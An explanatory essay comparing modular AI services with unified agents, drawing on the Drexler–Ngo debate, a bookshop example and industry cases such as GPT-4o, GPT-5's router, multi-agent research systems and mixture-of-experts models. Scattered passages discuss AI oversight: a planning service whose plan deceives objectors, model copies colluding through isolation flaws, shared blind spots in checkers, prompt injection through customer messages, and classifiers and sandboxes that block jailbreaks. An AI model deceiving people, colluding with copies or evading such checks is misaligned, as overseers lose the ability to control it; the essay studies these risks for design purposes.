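A split by deployed component puts parts in separate processes or on separate machines. A split by trained model gives parts different parameters, the numbers developers adjust during training until the model performs well. A split by permission lets each part read or change different things. A split by goal gives each part its own limited task, instead of having them all pursue one open-ended aim.

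Suppose the bookshop uses AI to sort customers' messages, decide on refunds, order stock and write replies. Its engineers could arrange these four jobs in several ways:

| Arrangement | Component | Model | Permissions | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models, each with its own process, permissions and task | split | split | split | split |
| Four copies of one model, each with its own process, permissions and task | split | merged | split | split |
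| Four different models in one process with one set of permissions | merged | split | merged | split |
| Four different models with separate processes and permissions, all working to raise profits indefinitely | split | split | split | merged |
| One model in one process with every permission, which handles one request and then stops | merged | merged | merged | split |

The last arrangement merges nearly everything, but it is not a unified agent because it pursues nothing after it answers the request. The four models that work to raise profits behave much more like a unified agent, even though they are deployed as separate programs.

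Software engineers have long experience of merging components and some experience of merging permissions. Segment's services had no training or goals of their own to combine. So even if every company on record had merged its microservices, that would help predict where AI models will run, but not whether developers will train them together or give them a common goal.

A reasonable worry is that the mergers make each other easier. Once the bookshop has one model with every permission, its owner can replace "answer this customer" with "increase our profits" by typing a new instruction. But this worry depends on why owners would want to give such an instruction, which has little to do with the overhead of a remote call.

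### How the goals could merge

Ngo describes one way separate AI services could become a single system. A chief executive might rely on one service for strategic advice and another to carry it out. If she can no longer improve on the advice, the company gains speed by removing her. The combined system then both decides and acts, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

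Drexler and Ngo differ on how strong the pressure would be. Drexler expects companies and armies to hand fast tactical decisions to AI systems, but he thinks strategy depends more on quality than on speed. A system that can make an excellent decision can also propose several excellent options, and senior people will probably want to choose among them. Ngo's argument applies once their choices no longer improve the result. They might keep their authority for legal reasons or because they like having it, but a rival that had stopped having people choose would then have an advantage.

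Ngo's other concern is the part that combines the services. To use them well on new tasks, it would need to understand the world broadly and follow complicated plans for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build this overseer from bounded services too, in which case they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with an undivided one.

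A bounded service can also produce an unbounded plan. In the comments on the Drexler summary, Wei Dai imagined asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service stops once it has delivered the plan, but the plan might involve deceiving people who would object. Shah answered that the dangerous aims would be in the plan rather than the service. He thought this made them easier to find and fix, though he said he couldn't really explain why. A person who reads the plan could reject it, but Dai worried that somebody might remove that check to save time and connect the planner directly to services that carry out plans.

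### What joint training changes

When engineers merge ordinary services, users may notice only that the result is faster or cheaper. If the bookshop's engineers train one model on customers' messages and refund records, it may learn that certain phrases often precede a fraudulent claim. Two models, each trained on only one of these sources, might never find the connection. Merging the training changes what the system can do, so developers may have a reason to merge even when separate models could communicate without overhead.

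Shah bases his prediction on this difference. In end-to-end training, developers adjust a whole system, from raw input to final result, instead of designing separate parts. In 2019 Shah observed that this approach had already beaten designed structures in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. Ngo thinks this is because people don't understand how the best internal structures work. He accepts that advanced AI may contain modules, but doubts that it can compete if people have to specify, or even understand, what each one does.

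Drexler answers that end-to-end training needs a definite task, while a general system has many. It is unclear what single measure of success would teach one system both to drive well and to make witty conversation. He adds that a driving system would be safer with a separate component that had learned about people in many settings. A system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds.

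The example supports Drexler's point less than it seems to, because a single model trained on both roads and playgrounds would also have seen the ball. Language models have also weakened his general point, since developers gave them a wide range of skills largely by training them to predict text. Still, a skill that benefits from being trained together with one subject may gain nothing from being trained with another. Drexler notes that researchers had trouble transferring what a system learned even between similar games.

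He also cites a translation system in which a managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands, and the small networks came to specialise. The system shows that division of labour can be efficient inside a model, but it also fits Ngo's view, because nobody had assigned the networks tasks that a person would recognise. Ngo remarks that if every useful part counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would too.

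### What a message leaves out

When the order service requests a price, it needs only a number in reply. AI services often have to pass on an understanding of a situation, which is harder to put in a message. If the service that sorts the bookshop's mail sends the refund service "damaged book, wants refund", the message omits that the customer would have preferred a replacement before Friday, and a faster network can't restore that information.

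Ngo gives the example of writing his reply. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another wrote the essay.

The best solution is for the sorting service to forward the customer's entire correspondence and for the refund service to send back any questions about it. This recovers most of what a short summary omits, but requires more reading. It may not recover everything, since a model can detect something without including it in its output.

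Losing some information between parts can also be useful. Newman's warehouse service received a packing list so that it wouldn't see card numbers, and Drexler lists limits on information among the ways to control an AI system. When services exchange readable messages, an inspector can also examine them. The pressure to merge parts should therefore be strongest in work like Ngo's essay, where every part draws on the same changing information, and weak where a short, definite message is enough.

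### One model in many roles

The bookshop's payment code can't write a delivery instruction, whether it runs as a separate service or as part of one program. But a general language model can sort messages, assess refunds and write replies, so the shop may not need four models. Ngo points out that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If AI services also need similar abilities, one system that has them all should be more efficient, especially if it can take on a new task without retraining.

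Hardware adds to this pressure. Four models that each take up 200 gigabytes of memory and are busy a fifth of the time need 800 gigabytes in total, even though they are mostly idle. One shared copy could do all the work in 200 gigabytes if requests can wait briefly when they coincide. Segment saved capacity in the same way by having all its destinations share one pool of workers.

But a general model can also make narrow services cheaper. Drexler observed in his later writing that developers can adapt such a model to a particular task with extra training or suitable instructions, which may give better results from a smaller model. Services that share a model also don't need the same permissions. The software around the model can let it issue refunds when it is handling a refund request but not when it is sorting mail.

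That software has to run outside the model. If the engineers give a model full access and merely instruct it not to issue refunds, they have a logical boundary that neither a compiler nor an operating system enforces.

### Skills without exact specifications

Engineers can specify what a postage function should return for every weight and destination, then test whether a new version returns it. The seL4 proof relies on a much more detailed specification of this kind. But nobody can completely specify a considerate reply to an angry customer. If the bookshop replaces the model that writes replies, the new one may accept the same input and produce the same kind of output, yet promise refunds more often.

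The lack of a specification makes AI services harder to replace and their boundaries less reliable. It also makes the services harder to merge, because engineers can't confirm that the combined model still behaves as the separate ones did.

Drexler replies that people can limit a service without specifying its skill. A translation system has a bounded task, even though nobody has an exact definition of a good translation. Developers can restrict what it receives and how much computing it may use, and they can test it separately. The bookshop could likewise use ordinary code to block any refund over £50.

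Such limits work better for actions than for words. The £50 rule blocks a £500 payment but not a reply that promises the customer £500. As with the shop's charge for a cancelled order, each part can follow its rules while the combination does harm. A checker has to compare the promise with the payment, and it may need the same hard-to-specify skill as the writer of the reply.

### Reasons to keep AI services apart

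Security can be a strong reason to keep AI services apart, and team independence may be another. A customer's message might contain text designed to mislead the model that reads it, so an engineer who followed OpenSSH's example would not let that model approve refunds. If forty teams rely on one model, an update that improves its refund decisions may change the replies that another team has just finished testing. Those teams share a release again, even if each runs its own copy, so some may prefer to keep an older version or train their own.

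On the other side, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and that companies are building agents because their customers want them. Demand for agents doesn't settle how developers will build them, since a product that books a whole holiday could still consist of bounded services. But training and customer demand could widen the goals of AI systems even if message overhead plays no part. Drexler himself worried that people might build agents simply to make as much money as possible.

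Which reasons prevail will also depend on who suffers when security fails. The bookshop saves money if it gives one model every permission, but if the model then leaks customers' addresses, the customers suffer much of the harm. Google had a stronger incentive to isolate websites in Chrome, because people can switch to another browser if theirs isn't safe.

### When the parts are copies of one model

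Drexler also wants services kept apart so that they can check each other's work. This works only if they make different mistakes, and copies of one model share whatever dispositions it acquired in training. Separating parts improves security only if they have different permissions and can fail independently.

Suppose three copies of a model review every refund claim, and each misses a tenth of the fraudulent ones. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same fraudulent claim about once in a thousand. If half of each copy's misses came from a shared blind spot, all three would miss about 50 in a thousand. A bug can also affect every copy of an ordinary program, but engineers can often give two services entirely different code. When one general model fills many roles, services that look unrelated may have the same weakness.

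Copies of a model that tend to make the same choices might also cooperate in ways their developers didn't intend, especially if a flaw in the isolation between their processes lets them exchange messages. Different models could use the same flaw, so isolating processes and varying the models address different problems.

Drexler considers diversity among AI systems essential for independent checks, and thinks it can also help prevent collusion. Developers can vary the training, the information and the task, for example by rewarding one model for finding errors in another's proposals. It is uncertain how much this helps when both began as the same general model, and even models from rival companies may have been trained on much of the same text. A separate checker also uses more memory and computing time than a shared model. If the bookshop uses one model for both jobs to save money, its diagrams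 will still show a refund service and a checking service, but the second may approve most of the first one's mistakes.

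## What AI developers have merged and what they have split

Developers have merged some AI systems that began as separate models and split others. For speech, OpenAI published how long users waited before and after it merged the models.

### Speech: three models become one

Suppose the bookshop lets customers phone an AI system. In the older design, one model turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads the reply aloud. ChatGPT's voice mode worked this way until 2024. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o that May, it reported that voice mode had taken an average of 5.4 seconds to reply when GPT-4 wrote the text and 2.8 seconds when the smaller GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4o processed and produced sound itself, and replied in 0.32 seconds on average.

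Most of the 5.4-second wait probably came from running the three models one after another, since each message between them would have taken only milliseconds. GPT-4o was also faster than GPT-4 at ordinary text, so the figures don't show how much of the speedup came from merging the models.

OpenAI gave loss of information as another reason. The language model in the middle received only words, so it couldn't detect a caller's tone or a second speaker, and it couldn't produce laughter in reply.

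The three-stage design remained in use. In 2025, OpenAI's guide for developers of voice products offered both designs and recommended separate stages to newcomers because they are predictable and leave a written transcript. With separate stages, the bookshop can check a reply's text and block an unauthorised refund promise before the caller hears it. It can also replace the speech recogniser without changing the other stages.

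### Driving: joint training with a separate check

Self-driving software traditionally has one module that detects cars and people, another that predicts their movements and a third that plans a path. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, a single neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. No published comparison seems to separate the effect of this merger from the effect of more data and computing.

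Developers can also train modules together without removing them. UniAD, a research system from 2023, has separate parts for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but training adjusts all of them to reduce errors in the final plan. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a similar compromise in December 2025. The parts of its system exchange learned numerical signals and train together, but they also produce a readable description of objects and roads. A separate layer checks each planned path. A year earlier, Waymo's researchers had tested a more fully merged model called EMMA. They reported that it could handle only a few camera frames at a time, did not use laser or radar sensors and needed a lot of computation.

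### Reasoning and chat: merged, split and merged again

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. This helps with mathematics and programming but takes more time and computation. At first, OpenAI offered such models separately from its chat models. In February 2025, Anthropic combined the two in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, arguing that people use the same brain for quick answers and careful thought.

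Alibaba's Qwen3 also combined them when it was released that April. In July the Qwen team switched to separate models, which it expected to be better. On a mathematics contest often used as a benchmark, the largest model's score rose from 24.7 to 70.3 per cent without reasoning and from 81.5 to 92.3 per cent with it. The new versions had also been trained further, so these gains don't show how much combining the modes had hurt performance. DeepSeek combined both modes in one model, V3.1, in August 2025. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, again offered both modes in one model.

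GPT-5, released in August 2025, consisted of a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question, though it looked like a single model to people using ChatGPT. OpenAI said it planned to combine these components into one model later. Within days of the release, Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that users were angry about the new arrangement.

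In December OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free plan and its cheap "Go" plan to the reasoning model. They now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they asked for reasoning. People disagree about why. Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes OpenAI's release note, which gave the reason as "to maximise choice". The headline of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* gives another. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short second-hand summary, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent in four months, but fewer people used ChatGPT each day because they preferred speed to better answers. The cost and speed explanations are compatible, since a reasoning model's answers take longer and cost more. The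 Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that OpenAI should have taught its users to wait.

The two models stayed separate after OpenAI removed the router for free users, who then had to choose between them themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) still presented a separate Instant model as ChatGPT's default for everyone.

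### A research team and a warning against teams

Many developers now split a job among several agents, here meaning language models that use tools in a loop. An agent may have a bounded task, such as looking up one company's directors, and stop when it is done. A "multi-agent system" can therefore be closer to Drexler's collection of services than to a group of unified agents.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research, saves its plan, and then typically starts three to five subagents that search at the same time. Each subagent has its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) and returns only a condensed report. The lead agent then either starts more searches or writes the answer, and another agent adds the citations.

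On Anthropic's internal test, this system scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent. One task was to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team of agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one at a time and failed. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent. But the lead agent waits for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search can delay everything, as with tail latency in ordinary services.

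The two designs also differed in how many tokens, or words and pieces of words, they used. In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many as chats, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. It considered them worthwhile only for valuable tasks, and a poor fit for most programming, where the parts of a job depend on one another.

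The day before Anthropic's post, Yan (2025) advised developers against such teams in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Yan works at Cognition, which makes a programming agent called Devin. He imagines asking a team to copy the game Flappy Bird. One subagent draws a background that looks like Super Mario, another makes a bird that moves wrongly, and a third has to combine them. Giving each subagent the full instructions doesn't solve this, because every action involves small decisions about style and detail that the others can't see. He prefers a single agent that works through the task in order, with another model condensing the history if it grows too long.

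The two companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Subagents can make conflicting changes when they write parts of the same program, but not when they only search. Yan noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at the time used subagents to answer questions but not to write code alongside the main agent.

He also describes developers merging two models' work into one. In 2024 many large models were bad at producing edits in the required format, so developers had them explain each change in words and gave the explanation to a small model, which rewrote the file. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions. By mid-2025, a single model more often decided on the edit and made it in one step. Developers had split the work to make up for a weakness in the large models, and they had less reason to do so once those models improved.

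### Cognition changes its advice

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some teams of agents now worked. In most of them, one agent makes all the changes and the others advise or review. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, about 58 per cent of them severe.

The reviewer works best if it starts without the writer's history. It then has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question an instruction that the writer simply followed. It also has less to read, which helps because language models are known to make worse decisions as the text they have to consider gets longer.

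Yan thinks two copies of one model share fewer biases than people would expect, because their behaviour depends so much on what each has read. The bug count shows that one copy can find some of another's mistakes. It doesn't test Yan's claim, because it doesn't show how many mistakes the copy misses or whether a different model would find more.

Cognition had less success with another arrangement, in which a small, fast model did most of the work and could consult a larger one when it got stuck. The small model was poor at recognising when it needed help and at choosing what to ask. Pairing strong models from different companies worked better, since each could handle the tasks it was best at. Devin can now also split a large project among copies of itself under a manager, although Yan says the managers had to learn not to assume that the copies had the same information they did. He still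 considers large groups of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction".

### How teams of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems running on seven software frameworks. They studied 150 of the records in detail and identified 14 kinds of failure. Their human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the total as 1,642 and notes that a language model labelled the failures across the full set.

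The failures fall into three groups: poor design or instructions, misalignment between agents (such as misunderstandings and withheld information), and missing or faulty checks of the result. In an earlier version with about 200 records, the shares were 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 per cent, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often the systems failed.

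Only the misalignment group, a little over a third of the failures, is clearly about the boundaries between agents. Unclear instructions and missing checks can also cause a single agent to fail. Since the records come only from multi-agent systems, they can't show whether one agent would have failed less often.

Different boundaries also produce different failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep private information. These agents have no shared conversation history, so they can't lose it, and some other failures on the earlier list don't arise either. Other failures appear only when the agents have different owners, as when an action is loyal to one owner but can be a failure for another.

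### Six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT, compared single agents with teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements: a single agent, a team with a coordinator, a team whose members debated as equals, a team that combined the two, and a team whose members worked alone. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps. The study covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test.

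| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Tasks in a command-line terminal | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +81 per cent in finance means success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. Across all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3 per cent.

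Financial analysis is easy to divide among AI agents. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news, and a coordinator combines their findings. Planning in Minecraft usually can't be divided. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks on a grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting needed real work, and used up much of its budget on messages between them.

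Teams whose agents worked separately did worst overall, partly because the program that collected their results joined them without comparing them or taking a vote. Kim and colleagues estimate that, despite the equal limit on steps, teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

They found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in held-out results. The model was better at predicting which arrangement would perform best, and was right in 87 per cent of held-out cases. Each software and terminal result rests on only 20 tasks per AI model, so differences of one or two percentage points in those results are unreliable.

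### Giving a single agent the same budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) held a different resource equal by giving a single agent the same limit on reasoning tokens as a whole team shared. Each question required several linked facts, such as a film's director, her birthplace and that town's river. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

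| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Best of five team designs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The single agent did better at every token limit except the lowest, which left too little room for useful reasoning in either design. The difference almost disappeared at the highest limits.

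Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M a message that one agent writes after reading C. Then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), which means the message can't contain more information about the answer than the text it came from. An ideal single agent could also imitate the team by writing M itself and continuing from there, so it never has to do worse than the team.

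Real models don't make perfect use of what they read. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the input with random tokens, a team of agents working in stages beat the single agent, apparently because the stages filtered out some of the noise. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced only 30 per cent, and when they added irrelevant sentences.

The theorem doesn't directly cover Anthropic's research system, because the subagents bring back information from web pages that the lead agent has never read. Their reports therefore aren't derived from the lead agent's context. Tran and Kiela tested only text questions, without tools.

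*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) checked how often earlier studies had made an unfair comparison. Researchers often compare a team, which makes many calls to a model, with one answer from one model. A fairer alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single answer, the team showed no gain over repeated answers. Across the nine studies in the audit, the teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines that used repeated answers or an equal budget.

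In one of those studies, Choi and colleagues found that five agents were more accurate when they voted without discussion than when they debated. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, a debate 71.5 per cent, and a vote 74.7 per cent. Discussion therefore seems to help if the debate is compared only with a single answer. The debate also used more computation than the vote.

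*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), however, found that two methods used computation more efficiently than repeated answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. One was debate, provided that it had more agents than rounds, and the other was a method in which layers of models build on one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested both methods on MMLU-Pro with an open-weight model, and neither beat repeated answers with the same number of tokens. When methods perform this similarly, the choice of model and the details of the set-up seem to determine which does better.

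*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how token use changed as more agents joined a team building a web application. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but total token use kept rising. A company pays for the total, so a team of eight is not necessarily the cheapest.

Most of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced, but they show that much of the apparent benefit of splitting came from using more compute.

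### The case for small models

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025), researchers at NVIDIA argued for a different kind of split, by model size. Agents make many narrow, repetitive requests, such as extracting a date or filling in a form. The paper proposes sending these to small models, which in 2025 meant those under about 10 billion parameters, and calling a large model only when a task needs it. It estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

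To make the change, a company would record its agents' requests, group similar ones and train a small model for each group. Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could handle between 40 and 70 per cent of the requests in three existing agent systems, but they didn't build the replacements and compare results.

They also consider the objection that many specialised models may sit idle, as Segment's separate workers did. NVIDIA sells hardware for both designs, so its commercial interest doesn't clearly favour either. Cognition ran into two practical difficulties with smaller models: one that rewrote files misinterpreted its instructions, and one that could consult a larger model failed to identify when it needed to.

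### One model spread over many machines

Some splits divide the computation within a single model. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts. For each token, a router inside the layer selects a few experts, and the layer combines their outputs. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Most of its layers select eight of 256 experts for each token and have one more expert that processes every token.

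The word "expert" is misleading because developers don't assign subjects to the experts, and they didn't in the translation system that Drexler cited either. When Mistral examined its Mixtral model, it found no obvious pattern in which experts handled which topics. The bookshop couldn't remove a "payments expert" or give it separate permissions, because no such part exists.

The experts often run on different machines, so they have a physical boundary without a useful logical one, the reverse of a modular monolith. Tokens must travel between machines at many layers. To limit this traffic, DeepSeek's engineers allowed each token to use experts on no more than four machines. They accepted the remaining traffic because the model was too large for one machine and because using only a few experts per token saves so much computation.

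Another split puts the two stages of a reply on separate machines. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps the processors busy with arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and each step mostly waits for data from memory. If both stages share a machine, one customer's long document can interrupt other customers' replies.

DistServe, a research system that Zhong and colleagues presented in 2024, runs the stages on separate machines, each with a copy of the model. In their tests, it served up to 7.4 times as many requests as existing systems within the same limits on delay. The operator can also add machines for whichever stage needs more capacity, as the bookshop does with its catalogue and payment services.

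After reading the prompt, the first machine has to send its stored results to the second. For a 512-token prompt and a model with 66 billion parameters, these results took up about 1.13 gigabytes. Ten such requests a second would need 90 gigabits a second of bandwidth, so the split makes sense only where machines have very fast connections. Other engineers keep both stages on one machine and cut long prompts into pieces, so that each piece delays other customers only briefly. Both designs use a single trained model to produce the answer.

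### Checks that stay outside the model

Developers have also kept some safety checks separate as their general models have taken on more jobs. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In an automated test, 86 per cent of attempts succeeded when the model relied only on its own training, and adding the classifiers cut that to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7 per cent and made the system refuse slightly more harmless requests.

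A year later, Anthropic reported a version that needed less computation. A simple detector reads internal signals that the main model already computes, and passes only suspicious conversations to a more thorough classifier. Part of the check thus moved inside the process it was checking, but the decision to block stayed outside the model's control.

Permission checks follow OpenSSH's example more closely. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. A hidden instruction in a web page might mislead the model, but it can't change those limits. Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use. The limits thus replaced many decisions by people, who may approve such requests without reading them.

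### Which pressures moved which boundary

Developers merged trained models mainly where one model's output left out information the next one needed, as in speech, or where one model had learned to do another's job, as in file editing. Waiting time was also a reason to merge, but it came largely from running models in sequence and hardly at all from the remote calls that slow down microservices.

Cost was sometimes a reason to merge and sometimes a reason to split. One agent was cheaper than several when the several had to read the same material, but separate machines were cheaper when two stages of the work needed different hardware. Cost also gave OpenAI a reason to keep a fast model beside a slower one. Within the same year, some companies merged reasoning and chat while others separated them, so that evidence doesn't point to a single dominant pressure.

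Developers kept permissions separate where a mistake could do serious harm, even when the same model worked on both sides of the boundary. None of these cases shows developers giving bounded services a common, open-ended goal because messages between them were slow or expensive. GPT-4o, for example, merged three models into one but still answered one caller at a time.
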